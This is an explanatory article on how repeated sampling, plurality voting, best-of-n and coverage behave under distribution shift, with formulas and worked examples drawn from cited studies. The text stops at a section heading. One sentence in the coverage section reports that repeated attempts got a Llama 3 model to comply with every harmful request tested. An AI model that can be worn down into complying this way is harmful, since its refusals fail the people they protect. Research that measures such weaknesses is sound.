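# Repeated sampling and out-of-distribution reliability in language models

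## What is repeated sampling, and what counts as out-of-distribution?

Repeated sampling means asking a language model the same question several times and combining the answers. Language models generate text partly at random, so runs on the same question can produce different responses, and combining several often works better than relying on one. The method needs no retraining, but each extra run takes more computation. Its value is less clear on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, because the answers all come from the same model and share whatever gaps its training left. Researchers call the difference between training inputs and test inputs a distribution shift.

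### How a model generates text at random

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the total, then draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. Before taking the exponentials, the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, T, so a token with score s gets the weight exp(s/T). If three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being drawn at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. Many systems also draw only from the k most probable tokens.

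An answer may contain thousands of these draws, and each token changes the probabilities of everything after it, so one different word near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different result. Commercial services vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, these rounding differences can change which one is chosen.

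Experimenters used to choose the temperature, often 0.5 or 0.7, but they can't on many recent reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped the sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Nette's software documentation, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error if a temperature is set, while Gemini silently ignores it. Repeated sampling still works on such models, but only at the level of randomness the provider has fixed.

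### Three uses for a set of samples

Suppose a farmer collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The right answer for his earnings is $18. Eight samples from a model might end in 18, 26, 18, 24, 26, 18, 32 and 9. The 26 comes from leaving out the eggs used for baking, and the 9 from not multiplying by the price. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used a version of this problem to introduce voting over samples.

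Coverage, which papers write as pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct. This problem is covered because three of its eight samples are correct. The same eight samples can also be used to estimate coverage for a smaller number of samples, by calculating the share of all subsets of that size that contain a correct answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula: with c correct answers among N, the estimate for k samples is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two samples out of these eight, the estimate is 1 − 10/28, or 64%. Coverage only measures whether a correct answer is among the samples, so giving the user the correct answer, 18, still requires a way to select it.

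A plurality vote returns the most frequent answer, here 18 with three of the eight votes. Papers also call this majority voting or self-consistency, although three of eight is not a majority. If the samples that answered 32 and 9 had also answered 26, the vote would have returned 26 by four to three, even though three samples were still correct.

Best-of-n returns the single sample that a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model (a second network trained to rate answers) or another language model. If the scorer always rated correct answers above wrong ones, accuracy would equal coverage. A scorer that gives higher ratings to tidy explanations might select a well-written solution with the wrong answer, 26.

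Single-sample accuracy, coverage and the accuracy of a selected answer can differ widely on real data. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, drew 80 samples from each of 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems. The model with the best single-sample accuracy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, was right 75.6% of the time. Its coverage at 80 samples was 91.7%, but a plurality vote over the same samples was right only 78.3% of the time. Selecting the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model gave 65.8% accuracy, which is worse than drawing a single sample.

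All three uses differ from letting a model reason at greater length in one attempt, although both approaches use more computation per question and are called "test-time scaling". A single long attempt follows one line of thought and, as Hariri and colleagues point out, can recover from an early misconception only by revising itself along the way. Separate samples each start afresh. A study that finds no benefit from longer reasoning on unfamiliar problems therefore does not show whether a vote over several attempts would have helped. A third family of methods searches over partial answers, dropping unpromising ones before they are complete.

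### Kinds of shift

Statisticians define a shift by comparing two probability distributions across training and test data: P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), the correct output given the input. Test data are in-distribution when both match the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shift, where only P(x) changes, from semantic shift, where P(y|x) changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a change in P(y|x) with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara.

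This scheme is of limited use for questions with a fixed right answer, because nearly every shift is a covariate shift. The greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, does not depend on the model's training data. The scheme therefore puts a typing error in the same class as a problem that requires a new idea. Sorting shifts by content is more informative, because there is little reason to expect sampling to help equally with both.

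| Kind of shift | What the model learned from | What the test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording or perturbed input | Stories without typing errors | The same kind of story with typing errors |
| Longer or more complex instances | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting rectangles in a dodecagon |
| New combinations of known skills | Common divisors of integers; roots of polynomials | Common divisors of polynomials |
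| Problems needing a new strategy | Counting five-letter words case by case | Counting n-letter words, where subtraction is far quicker |
| Another language or subject | Labelled examples in English | The same task in Japanese |

The typing errors come from *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). The three mathematical rows come from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose problems come from 40 computer templates. In the strategy row, the test problem asks how many words of length n can be formed from three letters when each letter may appear at most n − 1 times. The short solution is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Listing cases does not work for general n.

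The rows overlap. A translated question is also a reworded one. More complex instances are harder as well as less familiar, so a fall in accuracy on them has two possible causes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of exactly four letters and found that the models failed on strings of three letters as well as five. Three letters are hardly harder than four, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused the failures, at least in models of that size.

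### Why it is hard to know that an input is out-of-distribution

In principle, one can measure a shift by the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Zhao and colleagues prove that a model's expected error on test data exceeds its training error by at most a multiple of this distance, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. This is an upper bound, so a large distance does not always mean a large loss of accuracy. Computing the distance also requires both distributions, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company has the training distribution.

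*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the origins of pre-training data as largely undisclosed, so it uses publication dates to separate text a model could have seen from text it could not. But unseen text is not necessarily out-of-distribution. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a model may predict a text it never saw very well because the text resembles common phrases and familiar structures. For example, a mathematics exam set last week can be new to a model and still closely resemble its training data.

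Many studies simply take the shift for granted. Hupkes and colleagues, who reviewed 449 papers on generalisation, needed a separate category, "assumed shift", for experiments whose designers had not checked the relation between training and test data, sometimes because they had no access to the former. Others have found stand-ins of varying quality:

- Training a small model from scratch gives the firmest control. Zhao and colleagues did this with letter strings and two simple operations on them, and *At the Edge of Understanding* with a corpus of machine-written children's stories that should contain essentially no typing errors.
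- Fine-tuning a large existing model on invented material comes next. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that two such models answered their letter puzzles at random beforehand, which is decent evidence that neither had met them.
- One can restrict the test to models with published training data, as *OODBench* (2026) does for models that handle images and text.
- One can measure the distance between the prompts used for fine-tuning and those that users send later. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did so with MAUVE, a score that falls towards 0 as two collections of text diverge. It averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places.
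- The weakest stand-in defines the shift by the examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues showed models how to join the last letters of two words and then tested them on four. The test is longer than the examples, but the training data may well have contained longer ones.

Studying a model of letter strings gives researchers more control because its training distribution is known, but such a model bears little resemblance to a commercial assistant. Zhao and colleagues concede that their environment may miss much of the ambiguity and variety of natural language.

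### Two senses of reliability

In ordinary speech, a reliable model is one that is usually right, which accuracy measures. Researchers who study agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, often use "reliability" to mean repeatability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as success on every run of the same task, and sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run on a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ, while coverage, the chance that at least one run succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 90%, all of eight runs succeed only 43% of the time.

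These formulas do not work with a benchmark's average accuracy. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that repeated runs share conditions such as the difficulty of the task, which raises pass^k above the simple prediction. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the other half, its average is 50%, which would predict a 25% chance of two successes in two runs, but the true figure is 41%. Coverage at two samples is 59%, lower than the predicted 75%. A shift that makes some problems hopeless and leaves others easy will therefore reduce the benefit of extra samples even when average accuracy does not fall.

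The difference between the two senses is large for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but solved only 17.6% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-attempt accuracy, at 58.3%, and second on pass^20, at 46.9%.

A system can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which pass^k does not measure, and voting can make this more likely. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Two single samples match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Now let each run be a vote over 25 samples. The wrong answer wins about 85% of these votes, so two runs match about 74% of the time, while accuracy drops from 40% to 15%. With 101 samples per vote, two runs match about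 96% of the time and accuracy is near 2%. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. A user who gets the same reply twice therefore learns which answer the model tends to give, but little about whether that answer is correct.

### Comparing gains across a shift

The simplest measure of what repeated sampling adds is the gain, which is accuracy with n samples minus accuracy with one, in percentage points. A model that starts at 95% cannot gain more than 5 points, so researchers may also divide the gain by the headroom, the difference between 100% and the starting accuracy. A third measure is the change in the gap between accuracy on unshifted and shifted questions. The gap narrows by the gain on shifted questions minus the gain on unshifted ones, so this measure gives the same answer as the gain in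 points about which set benefits more, but can give a different answer from the gain divided by headroom.

Figures from Wang and colleagues show the contradiction. They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, and compared one greedy answer (close to, but not the same as, a single random sample) with a vote over 40 samples. Voting raised accuracy from 96.2% to 100.0% on MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems, and from 60.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems. GSM8K serves as the shifted set here purely for illustration, since nobody has established that it lies further from the model's training data.

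| Measure | MultiArith | GSM8K | Where voting appears to help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 3.8 | 17.9 | GSM8K |
| Share of headroom captured | 100% | 45% | MultiArith |
| Gap between the two | 36.1 points before voting | 22.0 points after voting | GSM8K, since the gap narrows by 14.1 |

Voting removed every error on MultiArith, the easy set, and fewer than half of the errors on the hard set, yet the accuracy gap between them shrank by more than a third. Part of that shrinkage occurred because MultiArith had no room to gain more. The share of errors removed is also unreliable near the ceiling, because when only 3.8 points remain, a few questions can change that share a lot. A claim that sampling "closes the gap" under shift is therefore hard to interpret without the starting accuracies on both sets.

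## How does a vote change accuracy as samples are added?

A plurality vote over many samples nearly always returns the model's most likely answer, so adding samples raises accuracy on problems where that answer is correct and lowers it on the others. Accuracy on a test set averages over both kinds of problem, so a distribution shift can change the gain from voting just by changing the proportion of each.

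### The limit of a vote

Suppose a model gives each possible answer to a problem with a fixed probability, and the samples are independent. As samples are added, the share giving each answer approaches that answer's probability, by the law of large numbers. If one answer is more probable than every other, it eventually leads the vote and stays ahead. Accuracy on the problem then tends to 100% if this modal answer is correct and to 0% if it is wrong. Across a test set, accuracy tends to the share of problems whose modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the modal ceiling. They also prove that if the modal answer is wrong but the correct one has some chance of appearing, coverage tends to 100% while the vote's accuracy tends to 0%.

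When a problem has only two possible answers, majority voting over samples is close to the setting of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if independent voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews the theorem and its later versions. For a language model, the theorem applies to one problem at a time, because the chance of a correct sample differs between problems. A model that is right 75% of the time on average may be right only 40% of the time on some problems, and taking more samples makes the vote less accurate on those problems.

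*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits error into a part that shrinks with more samples and a part that doesn't. It treats an answer's share of the votes as an estimate of whether that answer is right (1) or wrong (0). If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, the expected squared error of this estimate after n samples is p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)². For p = 0.4, the first term falls from 0.24 with one sample to about 0.01 with 25, while the second stays at 0.36. The vote can still pick the correct answer despite this error, because that answer only needs more votes than any other.

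### Winning with fewer than half of the votes

When there are only two possible answers, the correct one needs more than half of the votes to win, but when there are more, it only needs more votes than any other answer. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) compares two cases with the same per-sample accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the vote's accuracy tends to 0% as samples are added, but if two wrong answers get 30% each, it tends to 100%. With three votes, accuracy is 35% in the first case and 42% in the second. The extra 7 points come from three-way ties, which a random tie-break settles correctly a third of the time. If a question has K options and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct answer wins in the long run whenever its probability exceeds 1/K.

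Bay and Yearick analysed a public log of 256 samples for each of 500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH-500 benchmark) from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to about 45% by n = 64, and further samples changed little. Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of their samples. The other 25 points of the vote's accuracy came from problems where at least half of the samples were wrong, but the wrong answers varied so much that none was more common than the right one.

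Coverage on the same log reached 88%, so for about 43% of the problems, the samples included a correct answer that the vote did not return. Because the problems were not chosen to differ from the model's training data, these results show how voting works but do not measure the effect of distribution shift.

### How many samples a vote needs

The number of samples needed for a reliable vote depends on Δ, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. After n samples, the correct answer leads by nΔ votes on average, while the random variation in that lead grows in proportion to √n. The vote is reliable when nΔ is well above √n, so n must be some multiple of 1/Δ², and halving Δ quadruples the number of samples needed.

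*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough for the vote to be right with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. It also shows that for some problems 1/Δ² samples still leave a substantial chance of failure. If the model splits 60% to 40% between the right answer and a wrong one, Δ is 0.2 and the formula gives 150 samples for 95% accuracy, although about 65 are enough in this case. If the split is 51% to 49%, the formula gives about 15,000.

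Best-of-n needs far fewer samples than voting if its scorer always ranks the correct answer first. According to Huang and colleagues, it needs on the order of 1/Δ. In the 60–40 case, four samples would be enough, since the chance that all four are wrong is 0.4⁴, or under 3%. Voting thus uses most of its samples to identify the right answer by counting.

If the more probable answer is correct, the vote's error rate falls exponentially once the number of samples is large. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the exponent −ln(1 − (√u − √v)²) for two answers with probabilities u and v. For 0.6 and 0.4 this is 0.02, so each extra sample eventually removes about 2% of the remaining error. If the more probable answer is wrong, the chance that the vote is correct shrinks at the same rate.

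Most published curves flatten much sooner than these formulas might suggest. Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain in most of their tests. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) examined stored answers from four configurations of recent open models on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. Going from 9 votes to 17 added only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy on individual problems may still be changing, because gains on some can cancel losses on others in the average.

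Bay and Yearick propose a stopping rule based on the effective number of answers, 1/Σp(a)², which equals k when a model spreads its samples evenly over k answers. They recommend drawing a small multiple of this number, whose median was about 13 in the MATH-500 log. The rule is reasonable for that log but unsafe in general, because a 51–49 split has an effective number of about 2, yet a vote needs thousands of samples to reliably identify the more common answer.

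Other methods track the votes as they arrive and stop when one answer is clearly ahead. *CITE* (2026) gives a rule that limits the chance of wrongly declaring an answer to be the mode, no matter when sampling stops. Unlike an earlier certificate, it doesn't require the answer to have more than half of the probability. Such rules save computation, but they can only establish which answer is the mode. Stopping early doesn't correct a wrong mode either, because taking fewer samples changes the variance of the vote but not the mode (*When Self-Consistency Hurts*, 2026).

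### When a shift changes only the mix of problems

Suppose a model answers problems with two possible answers, and each sample is right 60% of the time on some problems and 40% of the time on the rest. On the first group, a majority vote over 5 samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. On the second group, accuracy falls to 32% with 5 samples and 15% with 25. The table gives the accuracy on test sets that mix the two groups.

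| Share of problems solved 60% of the time | 1 sample | 5 samples | 25 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 61% | 71% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 43% | 36% | 30% |

Suppose the 80% set resembles the training data and the 30% set is shifted. The model behaves the same way on each problem in both sets, but a vote over 25 samples raises accuracy on the familiar set by 15 points, from 56%, and lowers it on the shifted set by 10 points, from 46%. The gap grows from 10 points to 35. The single-sample scores alone give little reason to expect this.

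The symmetry of 60% and 40% keeps the arithmetic simple, but real test sets contain a range of probabilities. The effect still occurs in practice. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents votes that lose accuracy on hard science questions. The effect also makes it risky to tune n on familiar data. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* warns that if most of the problems used to choose n have a correct modal answer, larger votes can appear to help on all problems while accuracy falls on a minority of them. If that minority is larger in deployment, the chosen n may be too high.

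### Curves that change direction

Accuracy can also rise for a while and then fall. For a problem with two possible answers and a per-sample accuracy of q, going from 2m + 1 votes to 2m + 3 changes accuracy by

C(2m + 1, m + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(m+1) × (2q − 1).

Two further votes can change the result only if the existing votes are split as evenly as possible, m to m + 1. The factor 2q − 1 determines whether accuracy rises or falls: it rises when q is above 50% and falls when q is below. The factor q(1 − q) determines how long the change continues. It is largest at q = 50%, so accuracy on problems with q near 50% is still changing after it has settled on the others.

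Liu uses this formula to construct test sets that all start at 75% accuracy but respond differently to added votes. In one, each sample is correct with probability 0.9 on 70% of the problems and 0.4 on the other 30%. Accuracy rises to 78.9% with 5 votes because the easy problems improve quickly. It then falls because the hard problems keep getting worse after the easy ones have little left to gain. Accuracy is 74.6% with 25 votes and tends to 70% as more are added. The name "modal ceiling" is therefore slightly misleading, since accuracy with a few votes can be higher than the limit.

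Accuracy can also fall before it rises. In another of Liu's examples, the model always solves 7 in 12 of the problems. On half of the rest, each sample has a 0.6 chance of being correct, and on the other half a 0.2 chance. Accuracy dips to 73.8% with 5 votes, recovers to 76.0% with 25 and approaches 79.2% as more are added. It dips first because voting lowers accuracy on the 0.2 problems faster than it raises accuracy on the 0.6 problems.

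Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found such curves in real data. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, to check 500 factual claims from a dataset called AVERITEC, using between 2 and 1,000 samples per claim. As samples were added, accuracy rose and then fell. It rose on claims where the model's most common answer was correct and fell on the others. On one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so large votes almost always chose the wrong one.

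For a mixture of two kinds of problem, Chen and colleagues also derive the best number of votes. If the model solves a share α of the problems with probability p₁ and the rest with probability p₂, and the curve rises before it falls, the peak is near

n* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For Liu's first example, this formula gives 4.6, close to the peak at 5. The formula depends on α, so the best n for one set of problems may not be the best for another set with a different mix.

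Extrapolating from a few samples is also unreliable. Liu proves that, with two possible answers, J labelled samples per problem are enough to determine the accuracy of votes over up to J samples, but in general not over more, however many problems the test set has. For example, a vote over 25 samples is right 54% of the time on a problem the model solves 51% of the time, and 46% of the time on one it solves 49% of the time. That difference is easy to miss, but as samples are added, accuracy approaches 100% on the first problem and 0% on the second. If a test set has many problems close to 50%, the distance to the limit can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many samples.

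### Shifts that scatter answers and shifts that move the mode

A shift can also change how the model answers each problem. Suppose 70% of a model's samples are correct on familiar problems, and a shift reduces this to 40%. The effect on voting depends on how the other 60% are divided among wrong answers.

If a shift lowers a model's single-sample accuracy to 40%, the effect of voting depends on how the other 60% of the probability is distributed. When it is spread evenly over six wrong answers, each has a probability of 10%, and the correct answer leads by 30 points. A vote over 25 samples is then right more than 90% of the time, so voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. If all 60% goes to one wrong answer, the same vote is right only 15% of the time, well below the accuracy of a single sample. Single-sample accuracy and coverage are the same in both cases because they depend only on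 how often the model gives the correct answer.

Answers should scatter when a shift makes the model err more often at random points, for example in a long calculation. The most common answer is more likely to become a wrong one when the shift leads the model to the same misreading each time, as when a problem closely resembles a familiar one but has a different condition. These are predictions from the mathematics, and many real shifts probably have both effects.

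*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can produce strong agreement on wrong answers to unfamiliar problems. Jukić and Titov fine-tuned models on competition mathematics by training each to imitate a copy of itself that was given a worked solution. With a standard training objective (forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to words to which the copy gives high probability), Qwen3-8B improved from 61.4% to 84.1% on held-out problems from the training source. Its average accuracy on four other mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.9% to 43.8%.

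Jukić and Titov drew 16 solutions to each problem on those other benchmarks and compared the most frequent answer with the correct one. After standard training, the accuracy of the most frequent answer fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose above 60%, although one would normally expect a larger majority to be right more often. With their own training method, which leaves more probability on alternative continuations, accuracy instead rose from 60% to 89%. When 12 or more of 16 samples agree on a wrong answer, that answer is very probably the one the model is most likely to give, and drawing more samples will not correct the vote.

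This experiment, though, compares ways of training a model, not the same model's votes before and after a shift. The benchmarks were also all competition mathematics, so they differed from the training problems mainly in source and difficulty. The results show that the mode can move on unfamiliar problems, but not how often it does.

### The effective number of samples

Besides answering a question, repeated samples can help to estimate a model's average score on a benchmark. Their value for this purpose has a separate limit, which is easy to confuse with the limit on voting. Two samples on the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, because some problems are easier than others. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n samples on one problem are worth

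n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing everyone in one household tells a pollster less than interviewing the same number of strangers.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at between 0.4 and 0.6 for two Llama-3 models on two mathematics benchmarks. At these values, 10,000 samples on one problem give about as much information about the benchmark score as two independent samples. This matters for research on distribution shift, where suitable test problems may be scarce. With 30 problems and ρ = 0.4, even unlimited sampling is equivalent to only 75 independent observations, so a measured score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. Reducing that error would require more problems.

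A vote's accuracy can keep rising even though n_eff is capped, because the ρ in the n_eff formula comes from differences in difficulty between problems, whereas a vote takes place within one problem. In the earlier example with 80% of problems solved 60% of the time, ρ is 0.026, so n_eff can never exceed 39. Accuracy still rises from 71% with 25 samples to 79% with 101, and it approaches 80% as more are added.

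A vote would be less accurate if samples on the same problem were correlated for some other reason, for instance if the model's chance of success varied between sessions. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the MATH-500 log and found a correlation of only 0.0007, so treating the samples on one problem as independent is a very good approximation for that model. The vote stopped improving at 45% because of which answers the model gave most often.

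### What a record of right and wrong leaves out

Many evaluations store only whether each sample was correct. This is enough to calculate single-sample accuracy and coverage, but usually not the accuracy of a vote, which also depends on whether the wrong samples agree. Gui and colleagues give an example with 20 stored samples, of which 8 are correct. Suppose one picks 9 of the 20 at random and takes a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong samples all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers.

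The range is narrower over a whole benchmark but still large. For 9-sample votes on SuperGPQA, knowing only which samples were right or wrong left the vote's accuracy uncertain by 16 to 33 points for the four model configurations. Also knowing how many samples had no usable answer and how many options each question had reduced this to between 8 and 14 points. That still wasn't enough to tell whether 17-sample votes were more accurate on average than 9-sample votes. Determining that required the full count of each answer.

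Counting a problem as solved only when more than half of the samples are correct can underestimate the accuracy of a vote. Across 104 combinations of model and benchmark, Gui and colleagues found that the real vote scored higher than this count by a median of 5.8 points. The difference comes from correct answers that won with less than half of the votes. The two methods give the same result when a question has only two possible answers and the number of valid votes is odd, because all the wrong samples must then agree.

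If a study of a shifted test set publishes only single-sample accuracy and coverage, readers can't tell whether voting would have helped. If it also published how often the model gave each answer to each question, readers could calculate the vote's accuracy for any number of samples up to the number stored. They could also see whether the shift had made the model's answers more scattered or changed its most common answer.

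## How fast does the chance of finding a correct answer rise?

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, never falls as the number of samples grows. After many samples, further gains in coverage come mostly from problems the model rarely solves, and a distribution shift is likely to create more of those.

### One problem

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, coverage after n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, coverage is 40% with 10 samples and 99% with 100. At p = 0.1%, it is 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000.

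When p is small, the chance of getting at least one correct sample depends almost entirely on np, so a shift that divides p by fifty multiplies the number of samples needed by about fifty. Raising that chance to 50% takes 14 samples at p = 5% and 693 at p = 0.1%.

### A whole test set

On any single problem, the chance that all n samples fail falls exponentially with n. Across a test set, the share of unsolved problems usually falls much more slowly. After n samples, the model has probably solved most problems where p, the chance that one sample is correct, is well above 1/n, and few where p is well below it. Taking ten times as many samples mainly adds problems with p between about 1/(10n) and 1/n, and there may not be many of them.

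Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the average. Suppose p varies between problems according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many problems near p = 0. Averaging the chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, over this distribution gives the expected share of unsolved problems:

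Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and the approximation holds for large n. The unsolved share then follows a power law, so each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−α). If α = 1, a doubling halves the unsolved share. If α = 0.3, a doubling removes only 19% of it, and halving it takes about ten times as many samples.

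The exponent does not depend on β, which mostly describes the easier problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b at large n exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). They found no such tail when researchers repeatedly tried to get Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests. The attempts succeeded on every request within the researchers' budget, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

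### Problems out of reach

Under a pure power law, coverage approaches 100% as the number of samples, n, grows. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2025) allows for some problems that the language model never solves. If A is the share it can solve, coverage approaches A, and the gap between them shrinks as a power of n. For example, if the model can never solve 30% of the problems, coverage can't exceed 70%, however many samples are drawn.

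This ceiling is hard to estimate from a measured curve. Levi fitted the formula to results from three models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and obtained exponents of about 0.35 and ceilings between 93% and 100%. A second formula in the same paper, which assumes that attempts are correlated, also fits the curves well but gives ceilings between 80% and 95%.

Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that finite sampling can't distinguish a p of exactly zero from a very small one, so the useful question is whether a correct solution turns up within a feasible budget. If 1,000 samples are all wrong, for example, p could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. A solution can therefore be called "unreachable" only for a particular budget and particular sampling settings.

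### Two ways a shift can change the curve

Suppose that on familiar problems the chance p that a single sample is correct follows a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 3, which averages 25%. Two shifts could each reduce this average to 10%. One makes many more problems very hard but leaves them all solvable (α = 0.3, β = 2.7). The other makes 60% of the problems impossible for the model to solve (p = 0) and leaves the rest unchanged.

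| Samples | Coverage, familiar problems | Coverage, more rarely solved problems | Coverage, 60% unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 77% | 39% | 31% |
| 100 | 97% | 68% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 84% | 40% |

Single-sample accuracy doesn't distinguish the two shifts. The chance of finding a correct answer differs between them by only 8 points at 10 samples, but by 29 at 100. If the shift makes more problems rarely solved, going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds 16 points, compared with 3 on the familiar set, so the extra samples help more after the shift than before it. The same increase adds only 1 point if the shift puts problems out of the model's reach. Real shifts probably make some problems rarely solved and put others out of reach.

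### The 2024 experiments

The scaling result comes from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested language models on five tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), formal proofs, competitive programming (CodeContests) and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models for the first four tasks, and 250 per problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for the bug fixes.

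Coverage rose on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Small models sometimes gained the most in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B, for example, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often followed a power law in the number of attempts, though the fit was poor for some curves, including one on formal proofs.

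They also noticed that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, but displaced sideways, when the number of samples was plotted on a logarithmic axis. The one-problem formula would produce this pattern if moving to a weaker model divided every small p by about the same factor. A distribution shift that did the same would also move the curve sideways, and a user could compensate by multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor.

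Software tests and proof checkers can pick out a correct sample automatically, but the two sets of word problems had no such checker. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 79.8% with 100 samples to 95.3% with 10,000. The accuracy of answers chosen by plurality vote or by a reward model levelled off at around 100 samples, rising only from 38.7% to 39.8% over the same range. Many of the newly covered problems had correct answers in 1% of samples or fewer, which was too few to win a vote, and the reward model did not reliably find them either.

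Brown and colleagues did not choose their tasks for their distance from the training data, so these curves don't measure the effect of distribution shift. The closest evidence comes from Pythia, a family of older research models. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the training data. But on MATH, the coverage of a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%.

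### How much of the rise is guessing

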